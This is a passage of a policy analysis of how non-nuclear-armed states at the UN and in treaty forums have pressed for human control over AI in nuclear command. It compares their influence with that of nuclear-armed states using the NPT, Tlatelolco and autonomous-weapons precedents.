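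A permanent group could take up the subject anyway, since nuclear risk is already part of its work. It has no access to any state's command systems and could not check whether a government was keeping its promises. But it could work on problems that need no secret data, such as the lack of a definition of human control. It could take a few hypothetical systems, such as a model that ranks missile alerts, and set out what information and how much time an officer would need to overrule each one. Governments could then debate specific conditions. The group could also collect what each nuclear-armed state has published about AI in its nuclear forces, so that delegations in New York could ask better questions.

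According to Perera, the parties will next hold a full meeting in late November 2028, chaired by Indonesia. Any AI work before then will depend on the advisory group or on individual governments.

### A duty that could reach suppliers

The declaration is not binding, but the treaty contains two binding rules that could affect AI. Article 1 forbids parties to assist anyone, in any way, with an activity the treaty prohibits, such as possessing nuclear weapons. Article 5 requires each party to prevent and punish prohibited activities by people or on territory under its jurisdiction. A company based in a TPNW country that built warning software for another state's nuclear forces might therefore be breaking its home country's law.

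How far the ban on assistance extends is debatable. Writing software to plan nuclear strikes seems a clear case. Selling a general-purpose language model to a foreign defence ministry that later connects it to a nuclear planning system is a harder one, because the seller may not know. Most companies that build the leading models are American or Chinese and outside the treaty's reach, though several of the American ones have their European headquarters in Ireland, which is a party. A parliament in such a country could clarify the matter by naming nuclear command software in its law against assisting nuclear weapons programmes. The effect on the nine arsenals would be small, since the nuclear-armed states can generally find suppliers at home. Still, the ban on assistance is the only part of the treaty that could impose a legal limit on AI in nuclear command, and the parties could apply it without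 anyone else's consent.

### The General Assembly returns to the subject

Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of the Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. On 14 October, Sweden and SIPRI held a side event for delegates on how military AI might affect nuclear escalation. SIPRI (2026) reports that the speakers considered which uses of AI were likely to matter most and whether those uses required new measures to reduce nuclear risk or changes to existing ones. The head of the UN disarmament office's branch for weapons of mass destruction was on the panel.

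Sweden had abstained on Mexico's draft in 2025. The panel covered military AI in general and crises that spread between domains such as space and conventional warfare, and this choice of topic suggests that Sweden still wanted to work on the problem but preferred a wider approach. Russia and Pakistan had complained that Mexico's text separated nuclear command from these wider issues. An umbrella state such as Sweden might be able to support a future text that included them, and doing so would also remove one of the opponents' objections. Such a text would be harder to write, because armed forces use AI in far more conventional systems than nuclear ones and would resist limits on them.

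Another nuclear vote that autumn suggests what a more widely acceptable text might look like. On 27 October the First Committee approved Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日本の核廃絶決議案、国連第一委で150か国の賛成で採択 中ロなど7か国が反対*. China, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Iran, South Africa and Burundi voted against. France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not, although all three had opposed Mexico's text on AI a year before. Japan is an American ally and asks less of the nuclear-armed states, and the vote does not show which of these mattered. But it fits the earlier evidence that the three Western governments care who writes a text about their nuclear forces. Mexico could test this by submitting a draft on human control jointly with Japan or Australia. The opposition of South Africa, which presided over the TPNW conference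 a month later, suggests that a milder text can also lose votes among supporters of disarmament.

### What Mexico and others want next

Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, restated his country's aim in Madrid on 3 November, after a banking conference. He described a Mexican-led initiative under which AI would never make decisions involving weapons of mass destruction and humans would always take part in the decision to use them, as Luna reported in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). He also said that Mexico wants a larger role in developing AI and making semiconductors. That makes it hard to accuse his government of wanting to hold the technology back.

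Velasco's version differs from resolution 80/23, which his diplomats had written. It covers more kinds of weapon, because weapons of mass destruction normally include chemical and biological ones. But it covers less of the process from sensor to launch order, because, like the Lima statement, it concerns only the decision to use the weapons. Extending the rule to other weapons would also be awkward. Treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons completely, and a rule about who may decide to use them could imply that some decisions to do so were acceptable. Velasco was speaking informally and may have meant only nuclear weapons. If Mexico did intend to change the scope, it would be giving up the part of the resolution that goes furthest beyond what the nuclear-armed states have promised.

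Another Mexican official, the disarmament diplomat Braulio Fausto, made a case that fits the wider scope better. At an ICAN forum on 29 November, he warned that AI could carry bias and disinformation directly into military responses. By Karim's account, he added that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complex systems as well as the intentions of other states. The systems' outputs depend on the quality of the data and the situation in which an officer uses them. These problems arise before any leader makes a decision, so a rule about the final decision would not address them.

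The most specific request on AI at the review conference came from the Arms Control Association, a research and campaign group, rather than from a government. *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) recommended that TPNW parties demand technical talks among "the nuclear five" on best practices for reducing the risks of AI. The talks would cover nuclear systems and military systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and the five would report regularly on their progress.

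| Text or proposal | What humans should control | Who should act | Follow-up on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems | No state named for control; nuclear-weapon states to publish commitments | An item on the Assembly's 2026 agenda |
| Velasco, November 2026 | The decision to use weapons of mass destruction | Not specified | Not specified |
| TPNW declaration, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons, as the Associated Press reported it | All nuclear-armed states | No known task |
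| Arms Control Association, December 2026 | Decisions about nuclear use | The five nuclear-weapon states | Technical talks and regular reports |

Such talks would be more useful than another affirmation of human control, because engineers and officers could discuss how crews handle a doubtful warning without waiting for diplomats to agree on definitions. But the talks would leave out India and Pakistan, whose missiles can reach each other's territory in a few minutes. China had already rejected an American proposal for multilateral talks on strategic stability. TPNW parties can ask for technical talks, but they cannot make the five take part.

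### Can the treaty influence states that refuse to join?

Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, told reporters on the last day that the conference had already affected the nuclear powers. She cited British and French actions concerning victims of nuclear tests. The United Kingdom had opened an inquiry into its test veterans the week before, and during the conference France expanded its law recognising and compensating people harmed by its nuclear explosions. Parke said both governments knew that this was a key issue for the conference.

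The timing suggests that the conference influenced these decisions but does not prove it. France passed its compensation law in 2010, seven years before states adopted the TPNW, and a parliament normally needs months to amend such a law. British veterans had campaigned for decades. In July 2025 the United States also expanded compensation for people exposed to radiation from its nuclear programme, after a campaign by legislators from affected states. No TPNW meeting was near at the time, and the American government opposed the treaty. Domestic pressure can therefore produce such decisions without the treaty, though the conference may have given French and British campaigners publicity, or ministers a reason not to delay.

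The three Western governments wrote their 2022 pledge of human control for that year's NPT review conference, which is a more plausible reason for the pledge than the first TPNW meeting. In the case of AI, the same reasoning from timing could credit the TPNW meeting, because the governments published the pledge five weeks after it.

The Arms Control Association is sympathetic to the treaty, which makes its criticism valuable evidence. It told delegates that the TPNW had reinforced norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" to act on disarmament. Spending on nuclear arsenals rose 19 per cent from 2024 to $118.8 billion in 2025, according to ICAN figures cited by Karim. Governments planned much of this modernisation before the treaty came into force, so the increase does not prove that the treaty had no effect, but any effect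 has been too small to reverse the trend.

Some evidence suggests that nuclear-armed governments take the treaty seriously. In October 2020, just before the treaty gained enough ratifications to enter into force, the United States sent a letter urging states that had ratified it to withdraw. The letter shows concern about the treaty's effect on allies and public opinion, but it does not show a change in how the United States commands its own weapons.

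Supporters of the TPNW often point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined it, but in 2014 promised not to use such mines outside the Korean peninsula. It cancelled that promise in 2020, restored it in 2022, and agreed in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. The treaty very likely influenced American policy, since Washington described the 2014 change as a step towards the treaty's standards, but that influence was easy to reverse.

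AI in nuclear command is a harder target for outside pressure than mines or compensation for nuclear tests. Mines leave visible evidence in the ground, and doctors can examine the people they injure. The victims of nuclear tests can describe what happened to them, ask for their records and vote. A government that compensates them also gives up money, not military capability. People outside a government may not know whether its warning system uses AI, and until something goes wrong there are no victims to demand an inquiry. TPNW parties would have to apply that pressure themselves, and they would first need to find out what to ask about.

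## How their influence compares with that of nuclear-armed states

In 2025 and 2026, non-nuclear-armed states brought AI in nuclear command before the General Assembly and both treaty review conferences. There is no public evidence that any of the nine nuclear-armed states has changed a warning system or a launch procedure as a result. Whether these efforts amount to influence depends on whether influence means getting others to discuss a subject, affecting the wording they agree on, or changing what another government does with its weapons. A state can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

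### Agenda, wording and conduct

The TPNW parties have had most success in setting the agenda. Mexico brought AI in nuclear command before the General Assembly and got it onto the agenda for 2026 as well, over the objections of four nuclear-weapon states. RSIS considers this the resolution's real achievement, arguing that the sponsors gave states a forum to develop norms gradually instead of trying to constrain the nuclear-armed states directly, which would have been unrealistic. That forum is less secure than RSIS implies, since the resolution guaranteed a discussion at only one further session.

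Umbrella states have been nearly as successful with the broader subject of military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea made it a topic for summits and the UN General Assembly, and the Stockholm Initiative brought AI into NPT papers. The nuclear-armed states could have kept either subject out of the Conference on Disarmament, but not out of the Assembly.

Influence over wording depends largely on how a forum makes decisions. In the Assembly, Mexico extended the wording on human control from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the whole command system, without any nuclear-armed state voting in favour. In the NPT talks, one objection, apparently Russia's, was enough to remove a much narrower sentence. The nuclear-armed states have also supplied much of the vocabulary. For instance, the text from the Seoul summit repeats the 2022 formula of France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

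The nuclear-armed states influence each other's conduct far more than anyone else does. India is an example. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, which it attributes to the primacy of political control over the weapons. But ORF also argues that India has to keep pace with China and Pakistan, and must respond as other nuclear-armed states change their doctrines on AI. On this account, a Chinese decision to automate would influence India more than another UN vote would.

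Governments' statements are easier to change than their actions. India had made no known statement on human control of nuclear weapons by March 2024, but it made one in 2025 when explaining its vote on Mexico's draft. The draft's sponsors may well have prompted that statement, though India did not promise to change anything.

RSIS draws a more hopeful conclusion from the opposition to the resolution. It reasons that four nuclear-weapon states would not have voted against a non-binding text unless they thought it could create expectations about their behaviour. The argument has some merit, because an indifferent government could have abstained. But a government risks very little by voting against a recommendation, so the votes show that the four disliked the text but are much weaker evidence of whether it could affect their forces.

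| Group | Putting AI on the agenda | Shaping agreed wording | Changing conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPNW parties | Strong in the Assembly | Strong where a majority decides, weak in the NPT | No known effect on command systems; perhaps an Indian statement |
| Umbrella states | Strong on military AI in general | Moderate; they made the 2022 formula acceptable to others | No known effect |
| Nuclear-armed states | Strong in their own talks; able to block in consensus forums | Strong; three wrote the main formula and any NPT member among them can veto text | Complete over their own systems, considerable over rivals |

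### What each side has to work with

The most obvious resource of states without nuclear weapons is their votes, and the most underrated is probably their power to convene meetings. Norway, Mexico and Austria did not need permission to hold the humanitarian conferences that led to the TPNW, nor did the Netherlands and South Korea to hold their summits. A host chooses the subject and writes the first draft of the outcome document, but it cannot make nuclear-armed states attend or sign.

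Conference presidencies give non-nuclear-armed states similar influence in consensus forums. A president can introduce wording that no nuclear-weapon state would have proposed, as Vietnam's Do Hung Viet did on human control in 2026. But presidents want an agreed document, so they have a reason to drop any wording that a party refuses to accept.

Nuclear-armed states have less of an advantage in expertise than the secrecy around nuclear command suggests. Much of what can go wrong with an AI model is public knowledge, and SIPRI, one of the main research institutes on the subject, is in Sweden. A university in Mexico or Austria could put volunteers in front of a simulated warning system, give them two minutes for each alarm and record how many false alarms they reject. Volunteers are not trained officers, so the results would apply only loosely to a real crew. Diplomats could still ask nuclear-armed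 states about the resulting figure, and a government that thought it misleading would have a reason to publish its own.

A few umbrella states have a more direct means of influence because the American warning system runs partly through their territory. The Pine Gap base in Australia relays data from infrared satellites, and a radar in Greenland, a Danish territory, detects missiles coming over the Arctic. Canada and the United States jointly run NORAD, the command that warns both countries of an attack, and Canadian officers serve in it. These governments could ask how an AI model processes data from a station they host, or whether an officer can still see the original signal. Asking would be less confrontational than threatening to close a base, and the United States could answer in confidence.

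Supplying key parts of the chip industry probably gives non-nuclear-armed states little influence over military AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. In principle, the Netherlands or South Korea could refuse to supply any country that did not promise to keep its nuclear weapons under human control. But a model that sorts missile alerts may need very few chips, and a buyer could easily hide what it used them for. Both governments also depend on the United States for their defence. The Dutch have already restricted ASML's sales to China, largely under American pressure, so the United States, a nuclear-armed state, has used this source of influence more than the Netherlands or South Korea has.

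Nuclear-armed states can change the software around their weapons without anyone's consent, and they decide what outsiders know about it. This secrecy makes it difficult for diplomats to ask for a specific safeguard, because they cannot show that any state has adopted the dangerous use of AI they want to prevent. Secrecy also disadvantages the nuclear-armed states themselves, because a government that has kept an AI model out of its warning chain cannot prove this to a rival.

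Nuclear-armed states can also press their allies. In October 2016 the United States urged NATO members to vote against starting negotiations on what became the TPNW, rather than abstain. In the First Committee that month, every member voted against except the Netherlands, which abstained. But such pressure has limits. Nine years later, all 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained on Mexico's draft, either because Washington pressed them less hard or because they were less willing to vote against human control than against a ban.

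Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The US and Chinese governments can consult these companies about a model's weaknesses before anyone else learns of them, and can buy from them without depending on a foreign supplier. The companies could refuse such work or attach conditions to it, but their own governments, courts and employees would influence that decision much more than non-nuclear-armed states such as Austria or Kiribati would.

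### Where the pledge of human control came from

France, the United Kingdom and the United States may have written the pledge of human control for their own reasons, with other states only repeating and widening it. It is also plausible that the three made the pledge under pressure, after years of demands for lower alert levels and risk reduction.

The order of events suggests that the idea came from the three governments. None of the risk-reduction papers that non-nuclear-armed states prepared for the 2022 NPT conference called for a human to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by the US Congress, had already recommended that Washington publicly affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The Stockholm Initiative named AI in a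 paper four months later. In June 2022 the British defence ministry promised in its AI strategy to maintain human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times. The three governments made their joint pledge about six weeks later.

Later events also fit this account. ORF describes nuclear-armed states as having sought "a broad consensus around a loosely defined set of limits", and in 2023 the United States did try to persuade others to adopt the formula. The Trump administration kept the pledge in 2025 while rejecting UN governance of AI, which suggests that Washington's main reason for keeping it was not to please other countries at the UN.

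Outside pressure better explains why the pledge appeared where it did. If the three governments had wanted only to reassure or embarrass Moscow and Beijing, they could have used a speech or the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states. Instead, they put the pledge in a working paper for an NPT conference, alongside other measures on nuclear risk, a subject on which the treaty's parties had demanded progress since 2010. They were also about to face criticism for modernising their arsenals. Because the pledge described existing policy, they could offer it while giving up almost nothing.

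The most likely explanation combines the two. Officials and advisers in nuclear-weapon states had the idea before other states asked for it, and those other states' demands helped create the occasion for announcing it. The timing cannot establish more than that, because either explanation would make an announcement just before a major conference likely.

The later pledges had different causes. American officials publicly urged China to make the commitment in May 2024, and China did so six months later at a meeting with the American president. Pressure from another nuclear-armed state is the simplest explanation. The case for influence by non-nuclear-armed states is stronger for India, which made its statement in a debate that Mexico had forced.

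The drafting papers from 2022 would be the best evidence on the original pledge. They might show who proposed the sentence and whether officials justified it by the criticism they expected at the conference or by fear of Russian automation. An internal order from before 2020 requiring human control would support the first account, and a draft that gained the sentence only after consultations with Sweden or Germany would support the second. British government files normally reach the National Archives after about 20 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s, or longer if officials withhold papers on nuclear weapons. Interviews with the diplomats could provide evidence much sooner.

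Russia, Israel and North Korea have made no pledge, so they offer another test. If one of them made the pledge after private talks with a rival, that would resemble the Chinese case. If it did so during an Assembly debate, with no sign of a bargain elsewhere, the sponsors could claim some of the credit.

### Ireland's resolutions and the NPT

States without nuclear weapons have turned an Assembly proposal into a nuclear treaty before. In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed that the Assembly address the danger of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. The First Committee approved one paragraph of his draft by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, and he withdrew the rest. He raised the issue again every year, and the Assembly adopted Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960. No state voted against either resolution, though the Soviet Union abstained in 1959 and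 the United States in 1960.

In 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a fourth Irish text. It called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them and other states would not acquire them. These two commitments became the central obligations of the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968.

Aiken's weak start is encouraging for Mexico. His first paragraph received more abstentions than votes in favour, whereas Mexico began with 115 votes in favour. Aiken changed his text between sessions as the superpowers objected to different parts of it, and he needed three years to win the support of both.

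Hanson points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons clearly suited the strategic aims of the states that already had them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would place the heaviest duty, never to acquire the weapons, on all other states. Those states could refuse to sign, which gave them bargaining power, and in return they obtained the promise to negotiate on disarmament in Article VI, which Mexico helped to draft. States without nuclear weapons have no comparable promise to offer on AI, because they have no nuclear command systems to limit.

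They have also given up some of the leverage that the NPT once gave them. The treaty was due to last 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it. According to Hanson, the nuclear-weapon states pressed the others into extending it indefinitely without a vote in 1995, in exchange for further promises on disarmament and a stronger review process. Some governments have come to regret this. A party can still withdraw from the NPT, but a threat to do so over warning software would hardly be credible and would not make nuclear war less likely.

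In the Irish case, each superpower benefited from a rule that also restrained the other and its allies. The present case is similar in one important way, because the United States is safer if Russia and China keep people in charge of their launch decisions, and they are safer if the United States does the same. Mexico would be closer to Aiken's position if it could present human control as a limit on each nuclear-armed state's rivals. However, the duty would still fall entirely on the nine nuclear-armed states, and Russia has shown no interest in such a bargain.

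### The Treaty of Tlatelolco and its protocols

Mexico's best-known success in nuclear diplomacy used a different method, a regional treaty. In 1967, a little over four years after the Cuban missile crisis, Latin American states agreed in the Treaty of Tlatelolco to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, describes the result as the world's first nuclear-free zone. More than 20 countries signed the treaty initially, and all 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined.

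The negotiators wrote two protocols for outsiders. Protocol I asked countries with territories in the region, such as the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, to keep nuclear weapons out of those territories. In Protocol II, the nuclear-weapon states promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five have ratified it, beginning with the United Kingdom in 1969 and ending with the Soviet Union in 1979. States without nuclear weapons wrote the text first, brought it into force among themselves, and later obtained legally binding promises from every nuclear-weapon state. They have achieved much less on AI.

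The promises had limits, because several of the five attached their own interpretations when they joined. The United States, for instance, declared that it would reconsider its obligation if a member of the zone attacked with the help of a nuclear-armed state. Compliance was also difficult to check. During the Falklands War of 1982, British warships sailed to the South Atlantic with nuclear depth charges on board. The British government acknowledged this only in 2003 and maintained that it had not broken the treaty. If outsiders could not tell what a ship was carrying, they are unlikely to be able to check the software in a command bunker.

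Four of the six original sponsors of Mexico's draft (El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Mexico) belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones. Anduiza considers the Treaty of Tlatelolco a viable alternative to the present nuclear order and sees Latin America's work on AI as a continuation of it. He says the region is trying to prevent states from integrating AI into nuclear command at all, which is stricter than the Assembly resolution that Mexico wrote.

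Tlatelolco fits less well as a model for a treaty on AI. Its members could keep nuclear weapons off their own territory, and the nuclear-armed states' promise not to attack them removed a direct danger to them. They could add a protocol barring machines from deciding to attack a member of the zone. But a false alarm would most likely lead Russia and the United States to attack each other, and a protocol limited to the zone would not protect Mexico from the effects. The treaty is a better precedent for procedure, because it shows that states can open an agreement to the nuclear-armed governments and wait years for them to join.

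### The talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest precedent. These weapons find, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have been discussing them in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch accuses a handful of military powers, notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, of exploiting that rule to prevent progress.

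Supporters of regulating autonomous weapons turned to the General Assembly, as Mexico later did with nuclear command. The United Nations reported that the First Committee approved their first resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. India and Russia opposed it, and China, Israel and North Korea abstained. The other four nuclear-armed states neither opposed it nor abstained. Austria led the 2024 resolution, which 161 states supported. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. The number in favour rose to 163 in 2026, according to the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

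In Geneva, the Netherlands chaired the convention's expert group and from 2024 wrote and revised a "rolling text" of possible rules. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

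The convention's review conference in November was the chance to use this support. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's procedural objections led to some formal meetings being cancelled. Delegates argued over a handful of words through the last night and agreed on a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November.

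Under the compromise, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward, since the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but also a glass "half full or half empty".

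The outcome seems weak but better than nothing. The expert group now has instructions to produce a text by a certain date, which the sponsors of Mexico's resolution lack. But 163 votes in New York did not change the positions of the few governments whose consent mattered in Geneva. Support for a treaty was also smaller than the votes suggested. Some 60 of the states that backed the 2026 resolution are not among the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules, though the figures are not strictly comparable because not every UN member belongs to the convention.

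A binding treaty on AI in nuclear command would be even harder to achieve than one on autonomous weapons. It would face the same difficulty with consensus and many of the same opponents. Dozens of countries build or buy armed drones, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain many armies and manufacturers even if the great powers refused to join. Some observers already want to negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Only nine states have nuclear command systems, and a treaty without them would restrain none of them. Compliance could also be easier to check for drones, because investigators can recover parts from a battlefield and examine them.

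A political norm should be easier to establish for AI in nuclear decisions than for autonomous weapons. No government says it wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, whereas many armed forces openly want weapons that can choose targets without an operator, because jamming cuts the link to a drone and people react slowly. Governments in Geneva needed more than 12 years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, which suggests that definitions will take a long time in the nuclear case too. They have barely begun to discuss what human control of a warning system would require.

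### Inclusive summits and majority votes

Umbrella states and TPNW parties have responded to these obstacles in opposite ways. The Netherlands and South Korea, both umbrella states, chose mild wording to attract military powers, and gained the support of four nuclear-armed states in Seoul. Mexico and Austria, both TPNW parties, chose stronger wording that received 118 votes, none of them from a nuclear-armed state.

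The two strategies have helped each other more than the participants tend to admit. The Seoul text included the disarmament camp's goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. Mexico and its partners then cited existing pledges in their resolution, which made it harder for the governments that had made them to call human control unreasonable. The sponsors would have had less to build on without the earlier diplomacy by the nuclear-armed states and their allies.

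It is less clear that a strong demand makes a milder one more acceptable. Negotiators often hope it will, since a government that has rejected the Assembly's wording might accept a softer version to look cooperative. The NPT talks provide some evidence for this, because Russia was reportedly the only state to oppose the narrow passage on human control in May 2026. However, participants at the summit in A Coruña dropped the Seoul sentence on human control two months after the Assembly vote, which is evidence against it.

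The strategies clearly undermine each other when governments can choose between forums. The Dutch and South Korean resolution let France and the United Kingdom show that they took military AI seriously while opposing Mexico's. Abstentions by states under the American nuclear umbrella also made support for the central idea of Mexico's resolution look smaller than it was. If the 31 of them that abstained in committee had voted in favour, the draft would have received 146 votes, close to the 156 for the resolution on autonomous weapons that autumn.

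Hanson sees a broader trend behind such abstentions. She argues that middle powers that once bridged the gap between the two sides now lean towards the positions of nuclear-armed states and their allies, which makes them less able to mediate. For example, Sweden and Slovenia helped found the New Agenda Coalition, a group committed to disarmament, in 1998, but both have since left it and are now NATO members.

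The debate over autonomous weapons shows that the division is not inevitable. Belgium, a NATO member, joined Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand in proposing treaty negotiations on these weapons, which the United States opposed. A year earlier, Belgium had abstained on Mexico's nuclear draft. It evidently has more freedom on subjects other than the nuclear weapons that protect it. A proposal about how officers check the output of any military AI system might let it cooperate with Mexico again, and could cover early-warning software without requiring Belgium to take a position on deterrence.

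Non-nuclear-armed states would probably achieve more at present by dividing the work than by seeking a common text. TPNW parties can publish demanding questions about nuclear command because they have no nuclear-armed protector to offend. Canada, Denmark and Australia can put the same questions to Washington in private, and the stations and officers they contribute give them some claim to an answer. No non-nuclear-armed state has an equivalent channel to Moscow. Belarus, which Russia protects, has shown no sign of wanting to question it.
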